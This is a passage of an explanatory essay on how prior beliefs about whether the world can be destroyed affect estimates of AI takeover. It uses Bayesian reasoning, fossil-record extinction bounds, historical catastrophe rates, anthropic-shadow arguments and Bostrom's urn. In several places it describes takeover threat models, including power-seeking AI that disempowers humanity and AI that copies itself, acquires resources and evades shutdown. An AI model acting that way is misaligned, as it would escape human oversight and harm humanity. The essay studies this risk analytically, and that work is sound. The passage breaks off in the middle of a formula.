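# How prior beliefs about whether the world can be destroyed shape estimates of AI takeover

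## What a prior is and how it enters an estimate of AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Researchers and forecasters give very different probabilities for a takeover and for the disasters that might come with it. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who already disagreed about the danger. Half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The other half were specialists who worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that after eight weeks of shared reading and argument, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median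 worried participant at 20%.

The two sides may have disagreed because, before they did the reading, they held different beliefs about how easily anything, whether a natural hazard, an ordinary technology or a new one, could end humanity or bring it under lasting control. Someone who thinks this hardly ever happens can read the same material as someone who thinks it does happen and reach a very different estimate. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well, since both sides could summarise the opposing arguments.

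There is also a theoretical reason for the suspicion. Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start with the same probabilities, and their rationality and final probabilities are common knowledge among them, then their final probabilities must be the same. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, describes this result but calls the assumption of identical starting points problematic. Real forecasters also fall short of Aumann's conditions in other ways, so the theorem can't prove that the 22 participants started with different probabilities, but it does make their starting probabilities one of the few places worth looking for the source of their disagreement.

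### Priors, credences and evidence

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion, and a credence is the probability they give after counting it. Everyone starts with some knowledge, so a prior for AI takeover may already reflect everything a person knows about wars, plagues and earlier machines. When new evidence arrives, the old credence becomes the new prior.

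The likelihood ratio determines how far evidence should move a prior. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate, however striking it looks. Arguments count as evidence too, though their ratios are hard to measure. An argument's ratio is how much more often one would meet an argument this convincing if its conclusion were true than if it were false. People who have heard many convincing arguments for disasters that never came will put that ratio not much above 1, even if they find no flaw in this particular argument.

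The usual advice for setting a prior is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative, and look up the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Freitas-Groff (2023), who collected reference classes for advanced AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, defends this method partly because, according to research he cites, the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. He wants forecasters to treat the base rate as a starting point and then update it on the arguments about AI.

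It is hard to find a base rate for AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger, who co-wrote the study, compares the problem with forecasting deaths from lightning. Last year's count helps predict this year's. There is also a base rate for a random person's chance of dying by lightning fifty years from now, though it is less relevant. There is none for AI causing human extinction, and Karger calls the leap from cases with a base rate to one without very hard to understand. Somebody has to choose which past cases are close enough, and that choice can change the prior by orders of magnitude.

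Some people doubt that a single number can express a belief like this. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have stars on three more. One might reasonably answer 1 in 6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but 4 in 6 when asked whether a star *could* come up. Most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than randomness, so on this view a bare probability can hide what a decision-maker needs to know. That seems a fair complaint, but anyone who gives a number anyway still needs a starting point.

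### What "destroying the world" can mean

Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. People who talk about AI destroying the world may mean either, and some mean takeover. The talk *Will AI end everything?* separates two worries that often appear together. One is that AI will kill everyone, and the other is that AI will take control of the long-term future, so that humans never bring about the good things they hope for.

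These outcomes overlap but are not the same. An asteroid could cause extinction without a takeover, and an AI takeover could leave billions of people alive. Whether such a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to the survivors. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats this as a separate step in its six-premise case for worry. The fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. A takeover could also cause extinction. Of the AI routes that the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes, the one tied most directly to extinction involves losing control of a highly capable system, which might then remake the environment with no concern for whether people survive.

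"Destroyed" most naturally covers extinction and the broader category of existential catastrophe. An AI takeover counts only if losing control also deprives humanity of most of its prospects.

The estimates depend on how existential catastrophe is defined, and Rosenberg and colleagues defined it more narrowly than most writers do. They counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a large and prosperous population with no say in its own future would not count. The 0.12% and 20% figures are therefore estimates of existential catastrophe, not of takeover, and either group might give takeover a higher probability.

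Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction and takeover differ widely. Depending on how he combines his reference classes, his average prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 runs from about 0.03% to 4%, while his average prior for AI control over the resources humans now command runs from about 16% to 26%. The higher figures don't directly estimate takeover in the strict sense of lasting control against human wishes, because he measures only a share of resources, and he notes that AI control of those resources could in theory even increase human potential. Still, the gap shows why it is a mistake to use a tiny extinction prior for takeover unchanged. Doing so assumes that a species that is hard to wipe out is also hard to control, but evidence that humanity is hard to kill bears less on takeover, which need not kill anyone.

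### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for combining a prior with evidence is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Posterior" is the statistician's name for the credence after the evidence. To see why the rule holds, write H for the claim, E for the evidence and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives

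P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and leaves the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Now take two readers who meet the same evidence for AI takeover and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 10.

- The reader with a prior of 1 in 1,000 starts from odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%.
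- The reader with a prior of 1 in 25 starts from odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 24, which is a probability of 10/34, or about 29%.

Neither reader has made a mistake, and they agree about the evidence. Evidence that two people weigh alike multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. One reader's odds were about 42 times the other's at the start, and they still are. But the gap between their probabilities grew from about 4 percentage points to about 28, so an onlooker might think the evidence had increased their disagreement.

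Moving the sceptics in the study from 0.1% to 1% would take a likelihood ratio of about 10. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics would make this shift if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, and even after it, their estimate would have been far below the one the worried group already held.

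The same arithmetic applies to the original puzzle. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the two differ by a factor of 208. If both groups gave every argument the same weight, their prior odds must have differed by that full factor. But they may have weighed the arguments differently. Prior odds ten times apart, combined with likelihood ratios about twenty times apart, would produce the same two answers, so we can't distinguish these cases from the final numbers alone.

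Evidence used to set the prior has to be left out of the likelihood ratio, but with AI it is easy to count it in both. Suppose someone thinks about how humans have treated other species and raises the probability of takeover from 1 in 1,000 to 1%. If they then read an essay that makes the same comparison and multiply the odds by 10 again, they reach about 9% by counting one piece of evidence twice.

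### Two common starting points

Many people start from the belief that the world usually changes slowly and is hard to destroy. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their sceptics were somewhat anchored on this belief. Humans live in many places and in very different conditions, so anything that killed them all would have to reach everywhere and leave no group able to recover. New technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect, and its dangers tend to appear while there is still time to address them. Someone who starts here can agree that AI will become very powerful, but they have seen many long chains of reasoning about the future, few of which came true, and want to see a dangerous capability demonstrated before they change their estimate much. Observer selection weakens this argument, because only survivors can inspect the record of past dangers. The absence of a disaster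 that killed everyone is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Others start from the idea that new powers, especially more capable agents, have often ended what came before them. The worried participants had in mind the large mammals that went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Carlsmith calls building agents much more intelligent than ourselves "playing with fire", and his comparison with nuclear contamination explains why accident records might not reassure people who hold this view. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas an agent that wanted power would try to get it despite efforts to stop it. On this view, our long history of surviving rocks, germs and reactors is weak evidence that we would survive AI, because none of them was cleverer than we are. Carlsmith finds the comparison with other species suggestive but "far from airtight".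 Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

People seem to see the world as either robust or fragile in general, though someone could think humanity robust against hazards that have no intentions and fragile against rivals. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, in 2022, participants who rated biological risks high also tended to rate nuclear war and AI high. Karger, speaking to Rodriguez and Harris, reads this as an underlying belief about how resilient or fragile the world is, but grants that it might partly be optimism or pessimism. Participants might also have expected AI to make the other dangers worse, in which case a single belief about AI would account for all the answers.

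### Why a general belief matters for a specific scenario

A general belief about how fragile the world is includes a belief about each particular threat, so a person's views on pandemics and asteroids are relevant to their estimate of AI takeover, even though AI takeover has arguments of its own. Freitas-Groff makes this point about extinction, writing that the harder humanity is to wipe out, the less likely any given cause is to do it.

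A reader's general belief about whether the world can be destroyed determines how much evidence the takeover scenario needs. To reach a credence of 10%, a reader who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 111, while a reader who starts at 1 in 25 needs less than 3. A case that seems ample to the second reader will barely move the first, which will frustrate both if they think they are arguing about the case itself. Some threshold is necessary because frightening scenarios are easy to invent. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025), which discusses hazards from new physics, says that enormous stakes shouldn't sway anyone until we have a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability that we can be confident in. People with different priors disagree about how high the threshold should be.

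The general belief also matters if the specific argument fails. Suppose a reader decides that one of Carlsmith's premises is false, such as the premise that it is much harder to build AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do. That rules out the route to takeover Carlsmith describes. But he says it isn't the only version of the worry, so the reader still has to use the general belief to estimate the probability of takeover by other routes, including ones nobody has written down.

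Suppose two readers each give a specific argument a 10% chance of being sound, and each would put takeover at 50% if it is. That contributes 5 percentage points to both estimates. If the argument is unsound, the first reader falls back on an estimate of 0.1% and the second on 4%, so their totals are about 5.1% and 8.6%, and they seem to roughly agree. If somebody then refutes the argument completely, the first reader's estimate falls about fiftyfold, to 0.1%, and he regards the matter as closed. The second reader's estimate falls by more than half, to 4%, but he can't see why anyone would stop worrying about a 1 in 25 chance of losing control of the world.

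The first step is to set a prior from the record of human survival and of earlier inventions, before weighing the arguments about AI. The second is to apply that prior to AI takeover by deciding which past cases AI resembles and what the specific arguments add. The last is to check the prior by looking for the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's probability for the disputed claim, and by comparing what the prior implied with what has happened.

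## Setting a prior from human survival and past disasters

Forecasters can use humanity's past to set a prior for extinction in two ways. They can estimate how high the risk could have been given how long people have survived, or they can count the disasters that killed a large share of humanity and estimate how often one would kill everyone. The results range from about 2% a century to less than one in a trillion a year, depending on which record forecasters use and how far they extrapolate from it.

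### How long humans have survived

The survival method assumes that the risk of extinction is the same every year. Call it m. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through T years is 1 − m multiplied by itself T times. When m is small, that is very close to

P(surviving T years) = e^(−mT)

where e is about 2.718. A high value of m makes a long survival very unlikely, so a long survival is evidence against high values of m. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this to our own species, which is about 200,000 years old going by fossils from Ethiopia. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, mT would be about 14, and humans would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. If it were 1 in 87,000, mT would be 2.3 and the chance would be about 10%. They conclude that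 the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is about 0.7% over a century, and 1 in 87,000 is about 0.11%. A longer survival record lowers the upper limit on the risk. A fossil from Morocco may push the start of our species back to 315,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*, is about 2 million years old.

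| Start of the record | Years survived | Risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long | Risk that leaves a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% a century) |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.4% a century) | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07% a century) |
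| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07% a century) | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.01% a century) |

The 10% is the probability that humans would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the risk is higher than that. Someone with strong independent reasons to think the risk was higher could still think so.

The figures are also only upper bounds. To get a single estimate, a forecaster has to decide how plausible each level of risk seemed before looking at the record. If they treated every yearly risk m as equally plausible and then weighted each one by e^(−mT), the chance of surviving T years at that risk, the average would be 1/T. For our species that is 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.05% a century. A forecaster who found very small risks more plausible from the start would get a lower estimate.

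Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence, all of which implies yearly rates well below those limits. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years.

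By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. That is about five times as often as the 1 in 87,000 limit would allow if each one killed everyone, but humans have evidently survived them. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

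### Why the survival record covers only natural hazards

The argument works for dangers that our ancestors also faced and that haven't grown since. If the yearly risk was low for 200,000 years and something new then raised it, our survival during those years would not help us estimate the new risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore leave out nuclear war, engineered diseases, man-made climate change and AI.

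They suspect that these newer risks are much larger. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, his lower estimate implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times the most cautious limit for natural hazards. That calculation relies on one very bad year and a guess about how deadly nuclear war is, so it is weak evidence about the average year. It does show that a modern hazard could exceed the limit many times over without contradicting the fossil record.

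Some hazards are only partly natural. Air travel, for example, could carry a new disease to people it would never have reached 50,000 years ago. The limits are still useful here because they show how much modern life would have to have raised the risk for an estimate to be right. Someone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if they accept the limit from the whole genus. *Extinction of the human species* cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who thinks the figure for the genus neglects how old threats interact with the fragile systems that modern civilisation depends on.

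The same formula proves much less about a newer danger, because the record is shorter. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 2.9%, which amounts to about 94% over a century, there would still be a 10% chance of surviving that long. The 80-year record therefore rules out only extremely high risks, and anyone who thinks nuclear weapons are unlikely to kill everyone needs other reasons for thinking so.

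The record of living alongside highly capable AI is even shorter, so a forecaster can't use the fossil record's extinction rate of 0.01% a century as a prior for AI takeover, or even for extinction caused by AI. But the fossil record does limit how much of the total extinction risk can be natural. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction this century at several per cent must attribute nearly all of it to human activity.

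### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Humanity has never gone extinct, but many disasters have killed a noticeable share of it. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, counted them in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these happened after 1500, so the chance of such an event starting in a given year was about 2%.

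Steinhardt also found that among disasters that kill more than 1% of humanity, a disaster's probability is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it kills, so one that is ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about 5% over the next 25 years.

Purely as an illustration, suppose the line continued to r = 100%. A disaster that kills everyone is a hundred times as deadly as one that kills 1%, so it would be a hundred times as rare, at 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century.

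This figure could easily be too high. It rests on a handful of events, and the line overestimates how often smaller disasters happen. It predicts that disasters killing 0.1% of humanity would occur at a rate of 20% a year, but Steinhardt counted only 8%. The line could also overestimate the rate of the largest disasters, since killing the last tenth of humanity is probably much harder than killing the first. A disease spreads more slowly when there are fewer people to infect, and an army that has lost most of its soldiers and the farmers who feed it can't keep fighting. If each tenfold rise in severity above 10% made disasters a hundred times rarer instead of ten times, the chance of one that killed everyone would be 0.2% a century instead of 2%.

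Humanity's long survival is another reason to think the line bends. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−40), far below one in a trillion. Famine and disease are not new, so either the line overstates how often they would kill everyone, or they have become much more dangerous quite recently.

The 2% figure may also be too low. The count goes back only five centuries because earlier records are thin, and historians may have missed disasters even within that period. It includes no large nuclear war or engineered pandemic, since neither has happened. Disasters also make one another worse. Famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death arrived, and many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion came from drought, famine and disease rather than fighting. Treating each disaster as independent, as the line does, may underestimate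 how bad several could be together.

The rate of disasters might also be changing. Steinhardt's wider list, which includes anything that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century but only one of each in the second half. He thinks better food production may have reduced famine permanently, but he is less confident that the decline in war will last, because he credits it to a period of American dominance that may be ending.

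### What war deaths can and can't show

An estimate based only on wars can be much lower. It comes from fitting a statistical distribution to the share of humanity that wars killed each year, then calculating the chance that war kills everybody in a given year. With data from roughly the past two centuries, that chance can be less than one in a trillion.

The number is so small because even the worst year of war on record came nowhere near extinction. If civilians made up half of all war deaths, war killed about 0.3% of humanity that year, so a war that killed everyone would have to be more than 300 times as deadly. People who defend this result answer the objection that weapons keep improving by pointing out that defences improve too. The share of humanity that dies in conflicts has shown no clear trend since 1400, and the area that nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has shrunk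 by nearly 90% since its peak in 1962.

Critics answer that the wars people worry about may differ in kind from the wars in the data. One could apply the same method to deaths from car crashes and factory accidents and conclude that machines, including AI, will almost certainly never kill us all. That reasoning would wrongly treat AI as just another machine, and a war fought with engineered diseases might be just as different from earlier wars.

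Another reply is that a forecaster who knew only how many people asteroids had killed in the past 200 years would conclude that an impact killing a billion people was all but impossible. We know better because astronomers have other evidence. Defenders of the war estimate can object that asteroid deaths in any recent year are at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, while war deaths are only about two and a half orders short. The extrapolation for war is therefore smaller, but multiplying the worst case on record by 300 is still a big stretch.

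A more general problem with a figure like one in a trillion is that it assumes the fitted curve is almost certainly right. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of the curve but thinks there is a 1% chance that it's badly wrong and that war really has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone each year. Their overall estimate should then be about 1 in 10 million a year, nearly all of it from the possibility that the curve is wrong. That is still low, at about 0.001% a century. The war data therefore support a low prior for extinction by the kinds of war people have already fought, but not one as low as one in a trillion.

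### Whether survivors see a biased record

All of these records are open to an objection from observer selection, because only survivors can inspect them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) turned this objection into a calculation in *Anthropic Shadow*. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of possible history that nobody can observe because it would have left no observers.

They imagine a single catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. It had a probability P of happening in some past period, and if it did happen, humans had a probability Q of surviving it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that people who exist today have an eruption in their past:

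P(eruption | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the answer is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Among 1,000 planets like ours, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption, so 550 planets would still have people, and 50 of those would have an eruption in their history. Survivors who judged from their history would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it was really 1 in 2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

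The error grows as the chance of humans surviving the event shrinks. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues write that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. If they are right, our survival so far is least reassuring about the deadliest dangers. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, to the extent that scientists base them on traces on Earth. It hardly affects estimates for a collision with a black hole, which astronomers can base on what they know about other stars.

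Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, also looked for evidence outside the Earth to get round the problem. They accept that survival alone proves very little. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, anyone around to think about it would live in a region that had been lucky. But if such catastrophes were common, the lucky regions would mostly be ones where planets formed early, before a catastrophe happened. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare.

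To quantify this, they took an estimate of when habitable planets form and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region lasts until time t if catastrophes come every τ years on average. When τ is small, hardly any observers should find themselves on a planet as young as ours. This let them rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. On their account, human survival is not good evidence of safety, but cosmic accidents that would sterilise the planet are still very rare.

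*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a published reply, calls this a fundamental error that invalidates the conclusion. The calculation counts the danger to a region from the Big Bang onwards, so it only applies to catastrophes that could ruin a region before it had any planets. Vacuum decay, in which space itself would collapse into a different state, might do that, but most of the other catastrophes that Tegmark and Bostrom discuss would not. They discuss, for example, hostile robots that colonise space, and the reply points out that such robots would be more likely to attack existing planets than to wait for aeons in case one formed. If that's right, the argument still works for vacuum decay but is much less general.

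Even if the result holds in full, it doesn't cover most man-made dangers, as Tegmark and Bostrom say. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature at least a thousand times as often, but there is no comparable natural record for AI.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested this objection by asking how their limits would change if humans had needed a long time to develop language, writing and science before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, where this step has a constant probability of happening at any moment, the limits never change by more than a factor of about 2, however rare the step is. This is because if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, so our long past is still evidence against a high extinction rate.

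The limits fail only if science had to take almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of such advances doesn't look fixed.

### The case against the anthropic shadow

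The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is nothing to correct, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence.

He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Both know how often supervolcanoes have erupted on Earth. Jill would have found out if an eruption had killed everyone there, so her evidence has no survivorship bias. She can treat the eruptions like coin flips and conclude that their true chance is close to how often they have happened. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth, so he should reach the same conclusion. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is irrelevant to how likely eruptions are.

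The algebra agrees. Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions, and people survived all of them. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of this history is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor, the chance that none of the k eruptions was fatal, is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when we compare values of p. The best-supported value of p is therefore k/n, the observed frequency, no matter how deadly the eruptions are.

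If Jack already knew that the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, and knew that people had survived, he should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period in 11, which is lower by the factor of 5.5. But finding them in 1 period in 11 doesn't mean he should believe the true chance is 1 in 2. We can see why by comparing a true chance of 1 in 2 with a true chance of 1 in 11, given a history of 11 periods with one eruption and Q still at 0.1.

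- If the chance is 1 in 2, people had about a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods. If it is 1 in 11, they had about a 39% chance. So the fact of survival favours the lower value, with a likelihood ratio of about 280.
- Once we take survival as given, the chance of seeing exactly one eruption is about 39% if the true chance is 1 in 2, and about 10% if it is 1 in 11. So the number of eruptions favours the higher value, with a ratio of about 4.
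- Together, the evidence favours the lower value by about 72 to 1.

The shadow argument uses the second of these comparisons but leaves out the first, which Thomas calls base-rate neglect. He finds the same error in the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried out. They took it as given that humans survived long enough to become scientists, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once they count that evidence, their original limits need no correction.

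Thomas suggests that people find the shadow convincing because it resembles real cases of survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten centenarians anyway. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence for the diet. Nobody picked the Earth from among many planets because it had survived, so its case seems closer to the second. Thomas rests his conclusion on the analysis of Jack and Jill, though, not on this analogy.

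*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes much the same point using the example of a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. People under a blue sky would tend to find few catastrophes in their history, but once they have read that history, they learn nothing more from the colour of the sky.

Thomas's argument is weakest on how people should reason about their own place in the world. Some philosophers think that being a particular person is evidence about how many people there are, which matters here because an eruption that kills everyone changes how many people ever live. Thomas sets such effects aside because otherwise even coin flips would become hard to reason about whenever they affected the size of the population, but he expects others to disagree. Similar reasoning can produce much higher estimates. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) treats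 each of us as a typical member of everyone who will ever be born and gets a risk of 0.2% a year.

Still, Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about the anthropic shadow. On his view, human survival counts fully as evidence of safety, but only from hazards that were present while humanity was surviving. AI wasn't present, which is the problem with using the survival record to argue that we are safe from it. This problem doesn't depend on the popular objection that our long survival is no comfort because only survivors can look back, and that objection is probably mistaken about asteroids.

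### Whether humanity is hard to kill

Many low priors probably come less from calculation than from a sense of how hard it would be to reach everyone and leave no group able to recover. *Extinction of the human species* points out that people would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. Its author knows of no credible account in which a natural pandemic is the main cause of extinction. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

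Biology also gives some reason to think humans are hard to wipe out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that species with a large range and population and a varied diet are less likely to go extinct, and humans have all three. But humans also have long generations and fairly large bodies, which sometimes go with a higher risk. History offers some support for the argument too. Epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, by the estimate the review cites, but the survivors' descendants still live there.

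Dispersal can greatly reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose ten isolated communities could each restart the human population, and a catastrophe has a 50% chance of destroying each one. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten are destroyed is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. With twenty such communities, it would be about one in a million.

A prior of 0.01% a century from the survival record already reflects the protection our ancestors got from being spread out and eating whatever they could find. Lowering the estimate again because humans are spread out would count that protection twice. Only what has changed since then should move the estimate. There are far more people in far more places now, which helps, but most of them are vulnerable because they depend on distant farms and power stations.

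The more serious objection is that the argument assumes a hazard that doesn't adapt. An asteroid, for example, can't target the survivors of its impact. Diseases and predators do respond to their victims, but usually in ways that protect the victims. Steinhardt explains that when predators make their prey scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover, and meanwhile the prey evolve better defences. A disease that kills too many of its hosts can't keep spreading because it runs out of hosts to infect.

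Extinctions tend to happen when these brakes fail. A new predator can wipe out a species that has had no time to adapt to it, if the predator can live on something else as that prey runs out. Human hunters could do this because they ate many things, lived in many climates, coordinated and used tools, so they could keep hunting an animal long after it had become rare. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammal species went extinct, compared with about 4% at the normal rate, and the losses included nearly all of the largest species. Steinhardt follows a review which concludes that humans were the main cause in many places and that a changing climate made the losses worse. Many of the extinct species had ranged over whole continents, so a wide range was not enough to protect them.

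With a hazard of this kind, the deaths of the ten communities in the example would no longer be independent, because anything able to find and destroy one could probably do the same to the rest. In the extreme case, where all ten survive or all ten die, the chance of losing everyone is 50% instead of 0.1%. The strength of the resilience argument therefore depends on whether the hazard weakens as its victims become scarce, and a hazard that pursues its own aims might not.

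## Setting a prior from dangerous inventions and past warnings

Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about dangers that people invented recently, so some forecasters instead count the many inventions that people have feared, none of which has ended the world. If AI is one more feared invention, this record seems to justify a low prior. How low depends partly on which inventions a forecaster counts, but mostly on what they assumed before counting.

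### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes less comfort from the same record. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. They also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent something.

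Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have discovered it too, and they couldn't have confiscated all the glass. Of the huge number of people able to destroy a city, a few hundred would probably have done it.

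Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

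A prior for AI is the probability that one particular ball is black, whereas Bostrom's hypothesis is only that the urn contains a black ball somewhere. Suppose exactly one of the urn's 1,000 balls is black. The hypothesis is then true, and people who keep drawing will eventually reach that ball, but the next draw has only a 0.1% chance of being fatal. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis and still give AI a low prior, unless they have a reason to think AI is more dangerous than most inventions.

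Bostrom knows of no civilisation that its own inventions destroyed, but that record covers only the inventors, not others harmed by their technology. European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and the technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

### A rule for events that have never happened

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened in n trials. Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown chance p of ending the world. Before looking at the record, a forecaster gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to

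p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

This is the Beta(a, b) distribution, and the average value of p under it is a/(a + b). The numbers a and b work roughly like imaginary past trials, with a disasters and b safe outcomes. If n real inventions then arrive without a disaster, the forecaster multiplies each weight by (1 − p)^n, the chance of that happening. The result is a Beta distribution with b + n in place of b, so the probability that the next invention ends the world is

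a / (a + b + n)

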